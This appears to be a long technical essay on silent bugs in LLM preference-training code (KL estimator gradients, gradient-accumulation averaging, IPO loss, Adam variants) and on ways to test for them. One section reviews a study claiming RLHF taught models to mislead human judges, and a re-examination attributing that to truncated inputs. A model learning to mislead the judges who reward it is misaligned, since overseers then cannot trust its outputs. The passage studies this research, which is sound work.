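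### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained on math problems with several values of $\beta$. The gradients in this table are those from the one-token example:

| KL term | Gradient (correct: 0.222) | Training with up-to-date responses |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable for some values of $\beta$ |
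| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse for every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | 0.3 | Stable |

The runs with K1 in the loss fit the theory well. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and got curves nearly indistinguishable from those without a KL penalty. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, Qwen performed about as well with a small $\beta$ as without a penalty, while larger values made training unstable. This is expected if the term is only noise, since $\beta$ then sets the amount of noise. When Shah and colleagues made four updates per batch, every Qwen run with K1 in the loss collapsed.

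The evidence against K3 in the loss is more mixed. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward gave better models on every test. With $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6 percent higher in relative terms on math and 19 percent higher on college science questions. Llama's were 16 percent higher on math and 4 percent higher on science.

These comparisons used the same $\beta$ for both methods, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. K3's gradient was about a third larger than the correct one in the one-token example, and a smaller $\beta$ improved results with both methods, so some of K1's advantage may come from a weaker penalty. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against divergence from the reference model for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The curves for K3 in the loss and for the correct single-token gradient were about the same, which suggests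 that the intended and reversed divergences behave alike while the policy stays close to the reference model.

The difference was large when the two models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence alone. The correct single-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using K3 in the loss made little progress. A gradient that also included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster. This is distillation, not preference training, but it shows that the fault can matter in long runs where the policy moves a long way.

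Liu and colleagues explain why using K3 in the loss causes larger errors as the policy moves away from the reference model. The correct gradient multiplies the derivative of a token's log-probability by $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while K3 in the loss multiplies it by $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If the policy gives a token 1.01 times the reference model's probability, both factors are about 0.01. At 100 times the reference probability, the correct factor is 4.6 and K3's is 0.99, so K3 pulls the policy back far too weakly. At a hundredth of the reference probability, the correct factor is −4.6 and K3's is −99, so a single such token can dominate an update.

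### K3 as a deliberate regularizer

K3 in the loss can still work. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, it trained stably and also stabilized asynchronous runs that were unstable without any KL term. Liu and colleagues found that K2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model and gave steadier rewards, but they accept that K3 may suit someone who wants a milder constraint late in training. Other researchers had described K3's reversed divergence as one design among several, but Tang and Munos call it a bug.

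Putting K3 in the loss is an error if the intended objective is the formula in the GRPO paper. That formula subtracts the divergence of the policy from the reference model, which K3 in the loss doesn't optimize. K3 in the loss also doesn't exactly optimize the reversed divergence over whole responses, because that would require responses from the reference model. It does apply a token-level penalty, and it would be a legitimate variant if someone wrote down that penalty as the objective and chose it for its effects.

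There is little sign that anyone chose K3 in this way at first. According to Liu and colleagues, the GRPO paper justified K3 by citing Schulman's post, which points out that the estimate is unbiased. This is true of the estimate's value, but it does not justify using its gradient. K1 in the loss has no such defense, because its penalty has no effect on average and so cannot correctly implement any formula that includes a penalty.

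### The mean of means from 2021 to 2026

The averaging error from gradient accumulation spread differently. In the earlier example, where micro-batches of 10 and 90 tokens had mean losses of 2 and 1, it gave 1.5 instead of 1.1. In general, if micro-batch $i$ of $G$ has $m_i$ tokens and a mean loss of $\ell_i$, then

$$\frac1G\sum_i\ell_i-\frac{\sum_i m_i\ell_i}{\sum_i m_i}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m,\ell)}{\bar m}$$

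where $\bar m$ is the average number of tokens per micro-batch. In the example the covariance is −20 and $\bar m$ is 50, which gives the difference of 0.4.

The formula implies that the reported loss looks right if all micro-batches have the same number of tokens or the same mean loss, or if length and loss happen to be uncorrelated. The gradient can still be wrong in the last two cases, because a token's weight, $1/(Gm_i)$, depends on its micro-batch.

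Daniel and Michael Han (2024), who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, give the history in *Bugs in LLM Training*. Someone they identify only as Zhaofeng reported the problem in 2021. Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024, when he noticed that gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch at once.

The Hans then ran one program on batches of 16 examples, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The five runs should have matched, but the loss rose with the number of micro-batches. Rounding in the accumulated gradients, a popular explanation, was unlikely to be the cause, because accumulating in 32-bit arithmetic gave the same result. When the Hans removed the division by the number of tokens, all five loss curves coincided, so the division had to be the cause.

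They also compared the trained weights with those from a run on full batches. Splitting the batch changed the weights by 0.0068 (the length of the difference) when rounding was the only cause, and by 0.0196 to 0.0286 with the error. Because the larger change is only three or four times the size of rounding, it is easy to dismiss as rounding. This may help explain why the fault lasted for three years after the first report, even though a simple test reveals it.

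Their post also contains a proof that the faulty loss is always too high. This is not true in general, because the proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, so that shorter sequences have a higher loss per token. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 1 and the 90 tokens a mean loss of 2, the faulty code would return 1.5 instead of the correct 1.9. A tester who looked only for losses that are too high would miss such cases.

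The fix is to add up the token losses and divide once by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which the code must count before it processes the first micro-batch. Unsloth released a fixed trainer in mid-October 2024, and by October 17 the Hans had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its trainers. The fix may have introduced a new bug. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user asks why version 4.46.1 of the Transformers library multiplied the loss by the number of accumulation steps, then reports that a newer development version didn't. This is one person's account, but a test with two different splits would have caught that bug too.

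verl, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory kept the error for at least another year after Hugging Face's repair.

### Why pretraining code could average this way

Limozin and colleagues trace the error to pretraining code. Pretraining usually packs documents into sequences of a fixed length, and every token counts toward the loss. If each micro-batch holds four sequences of 4,096 tokens, it always has 16,384 tokens, so the mean of the micro-batch means equals the mean over all tokens. The error therefore shouldn't affect data packed this way, although the Hans warn that it affects pretraining as well.

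Fine-tuning breaks the assumption that every micro-batch contributes the same number of tokens to the loss, because responses vary in length and the mask removes the prompts. The same error occurs when several GPUs each average over their own tokens before combining the results, so a run can contain it even without gradient accumulation. The Dr. GRPO paper suggests that the division by response length in PPO code may also have carried over from pretraining.

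The error affects preference-training losses to different degrees. DPO computes one loss for each preference pair, so averaging the micro-batch means is correct if all micro-batches have the same number of pairs, even if the responses differ in length. GRPO is safe for a similar reason when it averages within each response, but it needs the correct token count when it averages over all tokens, as TRL and verl now do by default. When Limozin and colleagues reran two of the mixed-policy methods, they had to correct this error in the reinforcement learning losses of both.

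A user can also reintroduce the error with a custom loss function. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says such a function should accept `num_items_in_batch`, the count the trainer uses to scale the loss. A custom preference loss that ignores this argument and takes an ordinary mean can weight micro-batches equally again.

### Equal weight as a choice

One commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training* called the old behavior "a feature, not a bug" because it weights every example equally, whereas the repaired code weights every token equally. *loss reduction*, a personal blog post, also presents equal weighting of examples as a method with its own advantages. People can reasonably prefer either method, as the dispute over GRPO's averaging shows.

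But the faulty code gives examples equal weight only if each micro-batch contains a single example. Take four responses of 10, 90, 50 and 50 tokens:

| Micro-batches | Weight of a token in the 10-token response | Weight of a token in the 90-token response |
|---|---|---|
| (10), (90), (50), (50) | 0.025 | 0.0028 |
| (10, 50), (90, 50) | 0.0083 | 0.0036 |
| (10, 90), (50, 50) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| All four together | 0.005 | 0.005 |

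The same token can count five times as much under one split into micro-batches as under another. People usually choose the micro-batch size to fit the GPU's memory, and shuffling decides which examples share a micro-batch, so nobody could intend the objective to depend on both. A programmer who wants to weight examples equally can average over the tokens in each example first, which gives the same result for any split.

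Another commenter replied that there was no real choice, since the repaired code maximizes the probability of the data. That is slightly overstated, because even after the repair a token's weight depends on the number of tokens in its batch. The better argument for the repair is that gradient accumulation is supposed to imitate a large batch, and the faulty code doesn't.

### How the errors spread

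The error of putting the K3 KL estimator in the loss spread through copied pseudocode. Checking a GRPO trainer line by line against the paper's pseudocode will miss the error, because the two match. Comparing the trainer with a second implementation written from the same pseudocode will also miss it, because both produce the same gradient. Checking the trainer against the objective that the pseudocode is meant to optimize would reveal the error.

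Libraries can share an error because they depend on the same code. The averaging error in Hugging Face's trainers could affect any program that used them, just as DeepSpeed's optimizer error affected the libraries that run on it. Fixing a shared dependency corrects the error in every program that updates, whereas copied code has to be fixed in each copy. A participant in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that Transformers keeps a separate copy of much of its code for each model, so its developers had to apply the averaging fix to every model.

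Inherited assumptions are harder to trace. Someone can write a training loop from scratch and still take a mean per micro-batch because that was always correct in pretraining. Two programmers who believe that a good estimate makes a good loss can independently write the same wrong gradient. An error can also spread by both routes, as when the GRPO paper included an assumption about K3 and the libraries took it from the paper's pseudocode.

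Researchers found the KL error by deriving the gradient the code should have and comparing it with the gradient of the loss. Shah and colleagues then checked the result on a model of binary sequences simple enough to have an exact formula for the gradient. Such a check needs no second library, but someone has to suspect the right line of code and know the mathematics.

People found the averaging error by running the same program with different batch splits and comparing the results. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user found the cause this way, using one sequence of 7 tokens and another of 10. In a single batch, the sum of the losses is divided by 17, while accumulation divides one sequence's loss by 7 and the other's by 10. The tester doesn't need to know the correct result, only that the split shouldn't change it.

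Comparing two libraries could have exposed the averaging error even while both had it, but only if they split the batch differently. A careful tester would normally give both libraries the same micro-batch size to avoid irrelevant differences, which would hide the error. A better test compares the libraries once with matching splits and once with different ones, using responses of very different lengths. Changing the split doesn't expose the error in the KL term, because K3 has the same wrong gradient in any micro-batch. To find that error, the tester needs to check the libraries against a gradient computed from the objective itself, using a policy that has already moved away from the reference model.

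## When the reference implementation is wrong

A difference between two programs shows that at least one departs from the objective, but not which one. People tend to trust the original and change the other program to match it, but the fourth premise requires a better approach. The original can be the one that differs from other implementations, as OpenAI's Baselines was because of its frame limit, and a published formula can mislead, as the GRPO paper's did about the KL gradient.

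### A sum where the inventors meant an average

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from researchers at DeepMind, trains on the same preference pairs as DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is meant to stop the policy from overfitting:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(h^+-h^--\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Hugging Face added the IPO loss to TRL's DPO trainer in the release *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*. The code computed $h^+$ and $h^-$ by summing over each response's tokens, as DPO code does, but IPO's inventors had meant the per-token average. After the correction, Hugging Face noted in TRL's documentation that the IPO loss averages over each response's tokens, while the DPO loss sums over them.

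Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, so the target gap is 5. The chosen response has 20 tokens and log ratios that sum to 4, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and log ratios that sum to −5:

| | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | Gap | Loss | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | −5 | 9 | 16 | Narrows the gap |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 22.09 | Widens the gap |

The two versions push the policy in opposite directions on the same pair. The loss doesn't show this difference at the start of training, because all log ratios are zero and both versions return 25.

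Tuning $\beta$ doesn't easily make up for the error. If every response has $n$ tokens, summing with $\beta$ gives the same target gap as averaging with $n\beta$. In *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two models with ten values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.9. With 300-token responses, the summed loss at $\beta=0.01$ has the same target as the averaged loss at $\beta=3$. For any length above 90 tokens, the summed and averaged losses have no target in common over this range of $\beta$.

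Hugging Face published this comparison in January 2024 with results from the summed loss. After IPO's inventors pointed out the mistake, Hugging Face's researchers corrected TRL and repeated the runs. With the corrected loss, IPO did about as well as DPO and better than KTO, so the first version had underrated it. The ranking still varied between the two models tested. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), a series of explanatory posts, notes that IPO did well on Zephyr but not on OpenHermes.

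The release note *DPO important fixes*, for TRL 0.7.11, lists the IPO correction and mentions more consistent results but doesn't explain that earlier runs had used a different loss. Someone who had already published an IPO baseline could easily have missed what the change meant for that baseline. Other libraries may have copied the code. Cerebras, for example, notes in its DPO and IPO loss file that the code is based on TRL's trainer. Before the correction, comparing TRL with such a copy would have shown no difference.

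TRL's first version was not clearly wrong. The IPO formula uses the probability of a whole response, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, so the summed loss was correct by the printed formula. Readers had little besides the formula to guide them, because the IPO paper treats a response as a single action and, as Nguyen (2025) points out, contains no experiments on aligning language models. A tester who checked both versions against the paper would have accepted the one that IPO's inventors considered a mistake. It is best described as an error relative to what the inventors intended, and nobody could have found it without asking them.

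### Matching OpenAI's code, quirks included

In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Liu and von Werra of Hugging Face rebuilt the code behind OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 experiments in modern PyTorch. They deliberately treated the original as the standard and aimed to match OpenAI's learning curves. They also ran the original code, which worked only on a machine with eight GPUs of one particular type. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost, so they used similar datasets.

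On two tasks, continuing a text in a positive tone and continuing it with vivid description, the learning curves were nearly identical. To get there, the researchers had to copy many details that a reader of the 2019 paper might not think to check:

- OpenAI's code generates a fixed number of tokens and carries on even after the token that marks the end of the text. OpenAI's own later summarization code stops there.
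- It divides the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. Without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected in an informal test.
- It normalizes rewards with a variance that divides by the number of values, whereas PyTorch's default divides by one less.
- It gives each GPU process its own random seed but shuffles the dataset with the same seed in all of them. Huang, Liu and von Werra believe this is a bug.

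The last of these is awkward for anyone who treats the original as the standard, because a faithful copy has to include the suspected bug, and a program that fixed it would match the original less closely.

### Two versions of Adam

The most consequential difference was in the optimizer. Let $\hat m$ be Adam's running average of the gradient and $\hat v$ its running average of the squared gradient, both corrected for having started at zero. On step $t$, with learning rate $\alpha$, the two libraries change a weight by

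$$\Delta_{\mathrm{PyTorch}}=-\frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon},\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{TensorFlow}}=-\frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero (not PPO's clipping range), and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly the average of the squares changes. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, TensorFlow's constant is in effect 32 times as large as PyTorch's on the first step and 1.26 times as large after 1,000 steps.

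The difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's implementations of Adam matters when gradients are small. For a first gradient of 0.0001 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, PyTorch moves the weight by 91 percent of the learning rate and TensorFlow moves it by 24 percent.

To measure the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each optimizer. They also wrote a PyTorch version of TensorFlow's Adam. After two passes over the data, the policies had moved by different amounts:

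| | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's Adam, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The two optimizers led to similar performance with the smallest GPT-2. With the much larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version produced bigger jumps in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one run when the target was 6.

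The comparison found a real cause of the difference in training, but neither library has a bug. The paper that introduced Adam contains both formulas, one in its main algorithm and the other slightly later as a more efficient version. PyTorch uses the first and TensorFlow the second, so a setting copied from one to the other has a different effect.

### Why a close match doesn't show correctness

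If OpenAI had released the code with the flipped reward, a careful reproduction would have matched its learning curves too. A match shows that the second program does what the first does, including its mistakes. The reproduction is still useful because people can now build on the 2019 results in current software, and the work of matching revealed hidden settings.

The match also covers only part of the original work. The researchers didn't try to fully reproduce the summarization tasks, because a single run took almost four days at about $31 an hour and training was brittle. In the run they made, the reward rose, but they had trouble getting the policy to copy sentences from the article as OpenAI's policy had.

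Written explanations of a reference implementation can also contain errors. In a worked example of the KL penalty, Huang, Liu and von Werra take a response of three tokens whose log ratios between policy and reference model are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. They multiply these by $\beta$ and add them to a score of 0.4, but the RLHF objective subtracts them. With the starting $\beta$ of 0.15, the total reward should be $0.4-0.15\times0.261=0.361$, but the explanation gives 0.439. Adding the terms would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. Their program presumably has the right sign, since its curves match the original's. Someone who wrote a new trainer from the explanation could flip the sign of the KL penalty, which was half of the 2019 mistake.

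An apparent error can also be a difference in notation. The same post reports a typo in a later OpenAI paper, which says the weights of the reward model's last layer are initialized from $\mathcal N(0,1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model. The code uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The post treats the second parameter as the standard deviation, but most mathematicians use it for the variance, and with that convention the paper's formula matches the code.

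### A result that came from cut-off stories

Scientific results can depend on a fault in the original code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people but not at the tasks themselves. The two tasks were programming and QuALITY, in which a model reads a long story, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for it. The paper stressed that the effect was unintended and arose under a standard RLHF pipeline.

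In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the released code so that they could build on it. They reproduced the published pattern on QuALITY, where the reward rose during training while the share of correct answers fell slightly. They could have stopped there if they had only wanted to know whether the result was reproducible.

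The trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The released model from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases. These results made the researchers suspicious enough to read the code, where they found that the policy saw only the beginning of each story. The limit was 482 tokens, although the Llama 2 model could take 4,096.

GPT-4o judged that 88.6 percent of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4 percent of those in the validation set did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Given the full stories, it answered correctly 95 and 92 percent of the time, so its judgments are plausible but not exact. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

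Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. This required a model with a longer context, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also changed the reward model's prompt and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original policy had gone from about 52 to about 50. (Elsewhere they describe the rise as 36 to 70 percent.)

### What the repaired experiment can and can't show

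Because three things changed at once, Chandna and colleagues also ran the new setup with the shortened inputs put back:

| | Shortened stories | Full stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays near chance | Accuracy rises above 70 percent |

The second row is good evidence that the missing text kept the policy from learning the task, but weaker evidence that it caused the misleading behavior. In the new setup, accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose, even with the stories shortened again. Changing the model or prompts was therefore enough to remove the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that it was "entirely due" to the missing information. A run with Llama 2 and as much of each story as fits in 4,096 tokens would partly fill the empty cell and help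 to show whether the missing text was the cause.

The re-examination has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They tested only one of the two reward models used for QuALITY, and they did not repeat the study with human judges, on which the original paper's main claim rests. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. They did not train a repaired version, but would be somewhat surprised if these restrictions explained most of the effect. Each repaired QuALITY run took eight large GPUs about three days. They accept that RLHF can give models a reason to mislead people, and dispute only how much evidence the original paper provides for this.

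Chandna and colleagues printed a reply from the original researchers, who say the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They argue that human judges often lack time to check a long text, and that a reward model whose input omits the story simulates this. They also say that they neither prompted the policy to deceive nor directly rewarded deception, and that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning frameworks. They stand by their claim but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

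This defense of the reward model is reasonable but incomplete. In the earlier studies that the reply cites, judges who couldn't read the story had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer. The defense works less well for the policy, because a judge's lack of time doesn't explain why the model that writes the argument should be missing the text. The reply's only justification for that is that the practice is common, which the paper had not mentioned.

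Both sides agree about what the code does but disagree about what it was supposed to do. A second implementation of PPO would not have helped if it had received the same shortened token sequences. A comparison that started from the raw stories, with separately written data code, might have revealed the shortening. Reading the code may take less work. In a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the re-examination, a reader describes asking the AI model Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original repository. It found the shortened inputs and some possible PPO bugs, which the reader had not checked.

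### Cases with known answers

A tester can avoid trusting any implementation by choosing inputs for which the right output is known. When the policy and reference model are identical, the DPO loss must be $\log 2$ and the IPO loss must be $1/(4\beta^2)$. A different value can mean that someone loaded the reference model from the wrong checkpoint, left dropout on, or gave the two models different tokens. This check does not catch errors in the mask, the template or the sign.

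Passing numbers directly to the loss function avoids part of this problem. With the three log ratios from the example above, a score of 0.4 and $\beta=0.15$, code that computes the total reward must return 0.361. This test runs in a fraction of a second without a language model, and it would have caught the 2019 sign flip.

Gradients need more care because reinforcement learning code estimates them from random samples. On a tiny model, the tester can instead run the code on every possible response and weight each result by its probability. A three-token vocabulary and four-token responses give only $3^4=81$ possibilities.

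GRPO compares responses within a group, so the tester has to enumerate groups. Take a policy that chooses A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and groups of two. The code subtracts the group's mean reward, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and averages over the two responses. These are the gradients of expected reward with respect to A's logit that it should produce:

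| Group | Probability | Advantages | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two As | 0.64 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| One A, one B | 0.32 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two Bs | 0.04 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is $0.32\times0.25=0.08$, half the exact gradient of the expected reward, $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. The code is still correct. The mean it subtracts includes each response's own reward, which shrinks the gradient by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ for groups of $G$. For groups of 16, the reduction is only about 6 percent. A tester who didn't know this would report a bug, so an exact reference has to include this factor too.

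Enumeration would expose the wrong KL gradient that several libraries share, but it can't reveal faults that need a realistic model, such as a wrong chat template or a layer that gives wrong results only when it is split across several GPUs.

### Relations between outputs

Sometimes the right output is unknown but the effect of a change to the input is not. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Comparing different splits of a batch, which exposed the averaging error in gradient accumulation, is one example. These relations suit preference training:

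| Change to the input | What should happen | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses | The DPO loss rises by $\beta(h^+-h^-)$ | Swapped columns, wrong sign |
| Add padding | Log-probabilities of real tokens stay the same | Wrong positions, wrong mask |
| Split the batch differently | The gradient stays the same | Mean of means, lost micro-batches |
| Add 10 to every reward in a group | GRPO's advantages stay the same | Wrong baseline |
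| Put a marker at the end of the prompt | The marker reaches the model | Inputs cut short |

The swap relation follows from $\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z)=z$. For the earlier pair with $\beta(h^+-h^-)=0.3$, the swap should raise the loss from 0.554 to 0.854. Code that mixes up the two columns returns 0.854 first and 0.554 after the swap. The size of the change is the same in both cases, so the tester must compute $h^+$ and $h^-$ separately to know which direction is right.

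Padding often causes trouble because it can shift the model's position numbers. Huang, Liu and von Werra describe a case where OpenAI's program and Hugging Face's library pad a one-token prompt on different sides. When the position numbers are right, both return the same scores for the real tokens, such as −35.287 for the first entry. The scores at the padding positions differ widely (−35.3 and −26.9). This is harmless as long as the mask removes them, but a test that compared the whole arrays would report a false error.

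The marker test comes from the re-examined study. Chandna and colleagues added a closing line to each programming problem and checked whether truncation at the length limit removed it. It did in about 30 percent of cases. The same check on the QuALITY stories would have shown the original researchers almost immediately that most stories were cut off. A related check is to swap answers A and B in the prompt, which should change the letter chosen by a policy that uses the story but not by one that always outputs B.

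None of these relations would have settled whether the IPO loss should be summed or averaged. Both versions behave as expected under swaps, padding and splits, because each is a consistent objective. Relations can show that code is inconsistent with itself or with a stated rule, but they can't determine which of two coherent readings of a paper is correct.

### Rules learned from earlier runs

Writing such rules by hand takes time, and people forget some. TrainCheck, the rule-learning tool mentioned earlier, was presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2025 and learns rules automatically. It records function calls and the state of the model during trusted runs, then looks for relations that held throughout. For example, it might learn that copies of the same weight on different GPUs stay equal. It also determines when each rule applies, since some weights are supposed to differ between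 GPUs.

TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 known errors that its developers reproduced, and it also found 6 previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. The new bugs are stronger evidence that the tool works, because nobody could have designed it around them.

The trusted runs can contain a mistake too. If they all average the micro-batch means, the tool won't flag the same averaging in a new run. Its rules also describe how training normally proceeds, so they are better suited to catching a weight that stops updating or copies that drift apart than a loss that consistently optimizes the wrong formula. Enumeration is better for catching mistakes like the GRPO papers' KL gradient, which would look normal in every run.

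### Measuring a test suite with planted faults

A tester who has collected several of these checks still doesn't know what share of errors they catch. The way to find out is to plant faults deliberately, a practice called mutation testing:

1. Write a list of faults, preferably from real cases: a flipped reward, a mask shifted by one token, swapped columns, a mean of means, a sum in place of an average, a dropped micro-batch.
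2. Insert one fault at a time into a working copy of the training code.
3. Run every test on the altered copy and record which ones fail.
4. Run the same tests on the unaltered code, several times with different seeds, to count false alarms.
5. Divide the number of faults caught by the number planted.

Some planted faults, such as including the prompt in the mask of a plain DPO run, don't affect training. The tester should decide beforehand how to count them.

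Planted faults quickly expose weak tests. One test in a copy of TRL's DPO test suite hosted by Hugging Face trains a tiny model, then checks that the run logged a loss and that the weights changed. Code with swapped columns or the wrong IPO loss would still do both, so it would pass. The test is useful for catching crashes but would detect almost no silent errors.

The number of planted faults limits how precisely the detection rate can be measured. A suite that catches 18 of 20 has a rate of 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 68 to 99 percent. Even a suite that caught all 20 could plausibly miss one fault in seven. Planting hundreds of faults is feasible for tests that run in seconds, but much less feasible for tests that require whole training runs.

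In a differential test, the location of the planted fault also matters. A fault in only one of two libraries tests whether the comparison can detect it. If both libraries have the same fault, the comparison will usually miss it, and the tester learns which other checks would catch it. For example, a tester could put K3 in the loss of two GRPO trainers and confirm that enumeration detects that the gradient is wrong when the comparison doesn't.

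The hardest question is whether planted faults resemble real ones. Suppose a suite catches 18 of 20 planted faults and also finds 9 real faults. If real faults were just as easy to find, there would be about 10, with one still undiscovered. But faults that have survived years of use are probably harder to find than the ones a tester thinks to plant, so the true number is likely to be higher. Choosing faults to plant from past bug reports reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the reports contain only faults that somebody eventually noticed.
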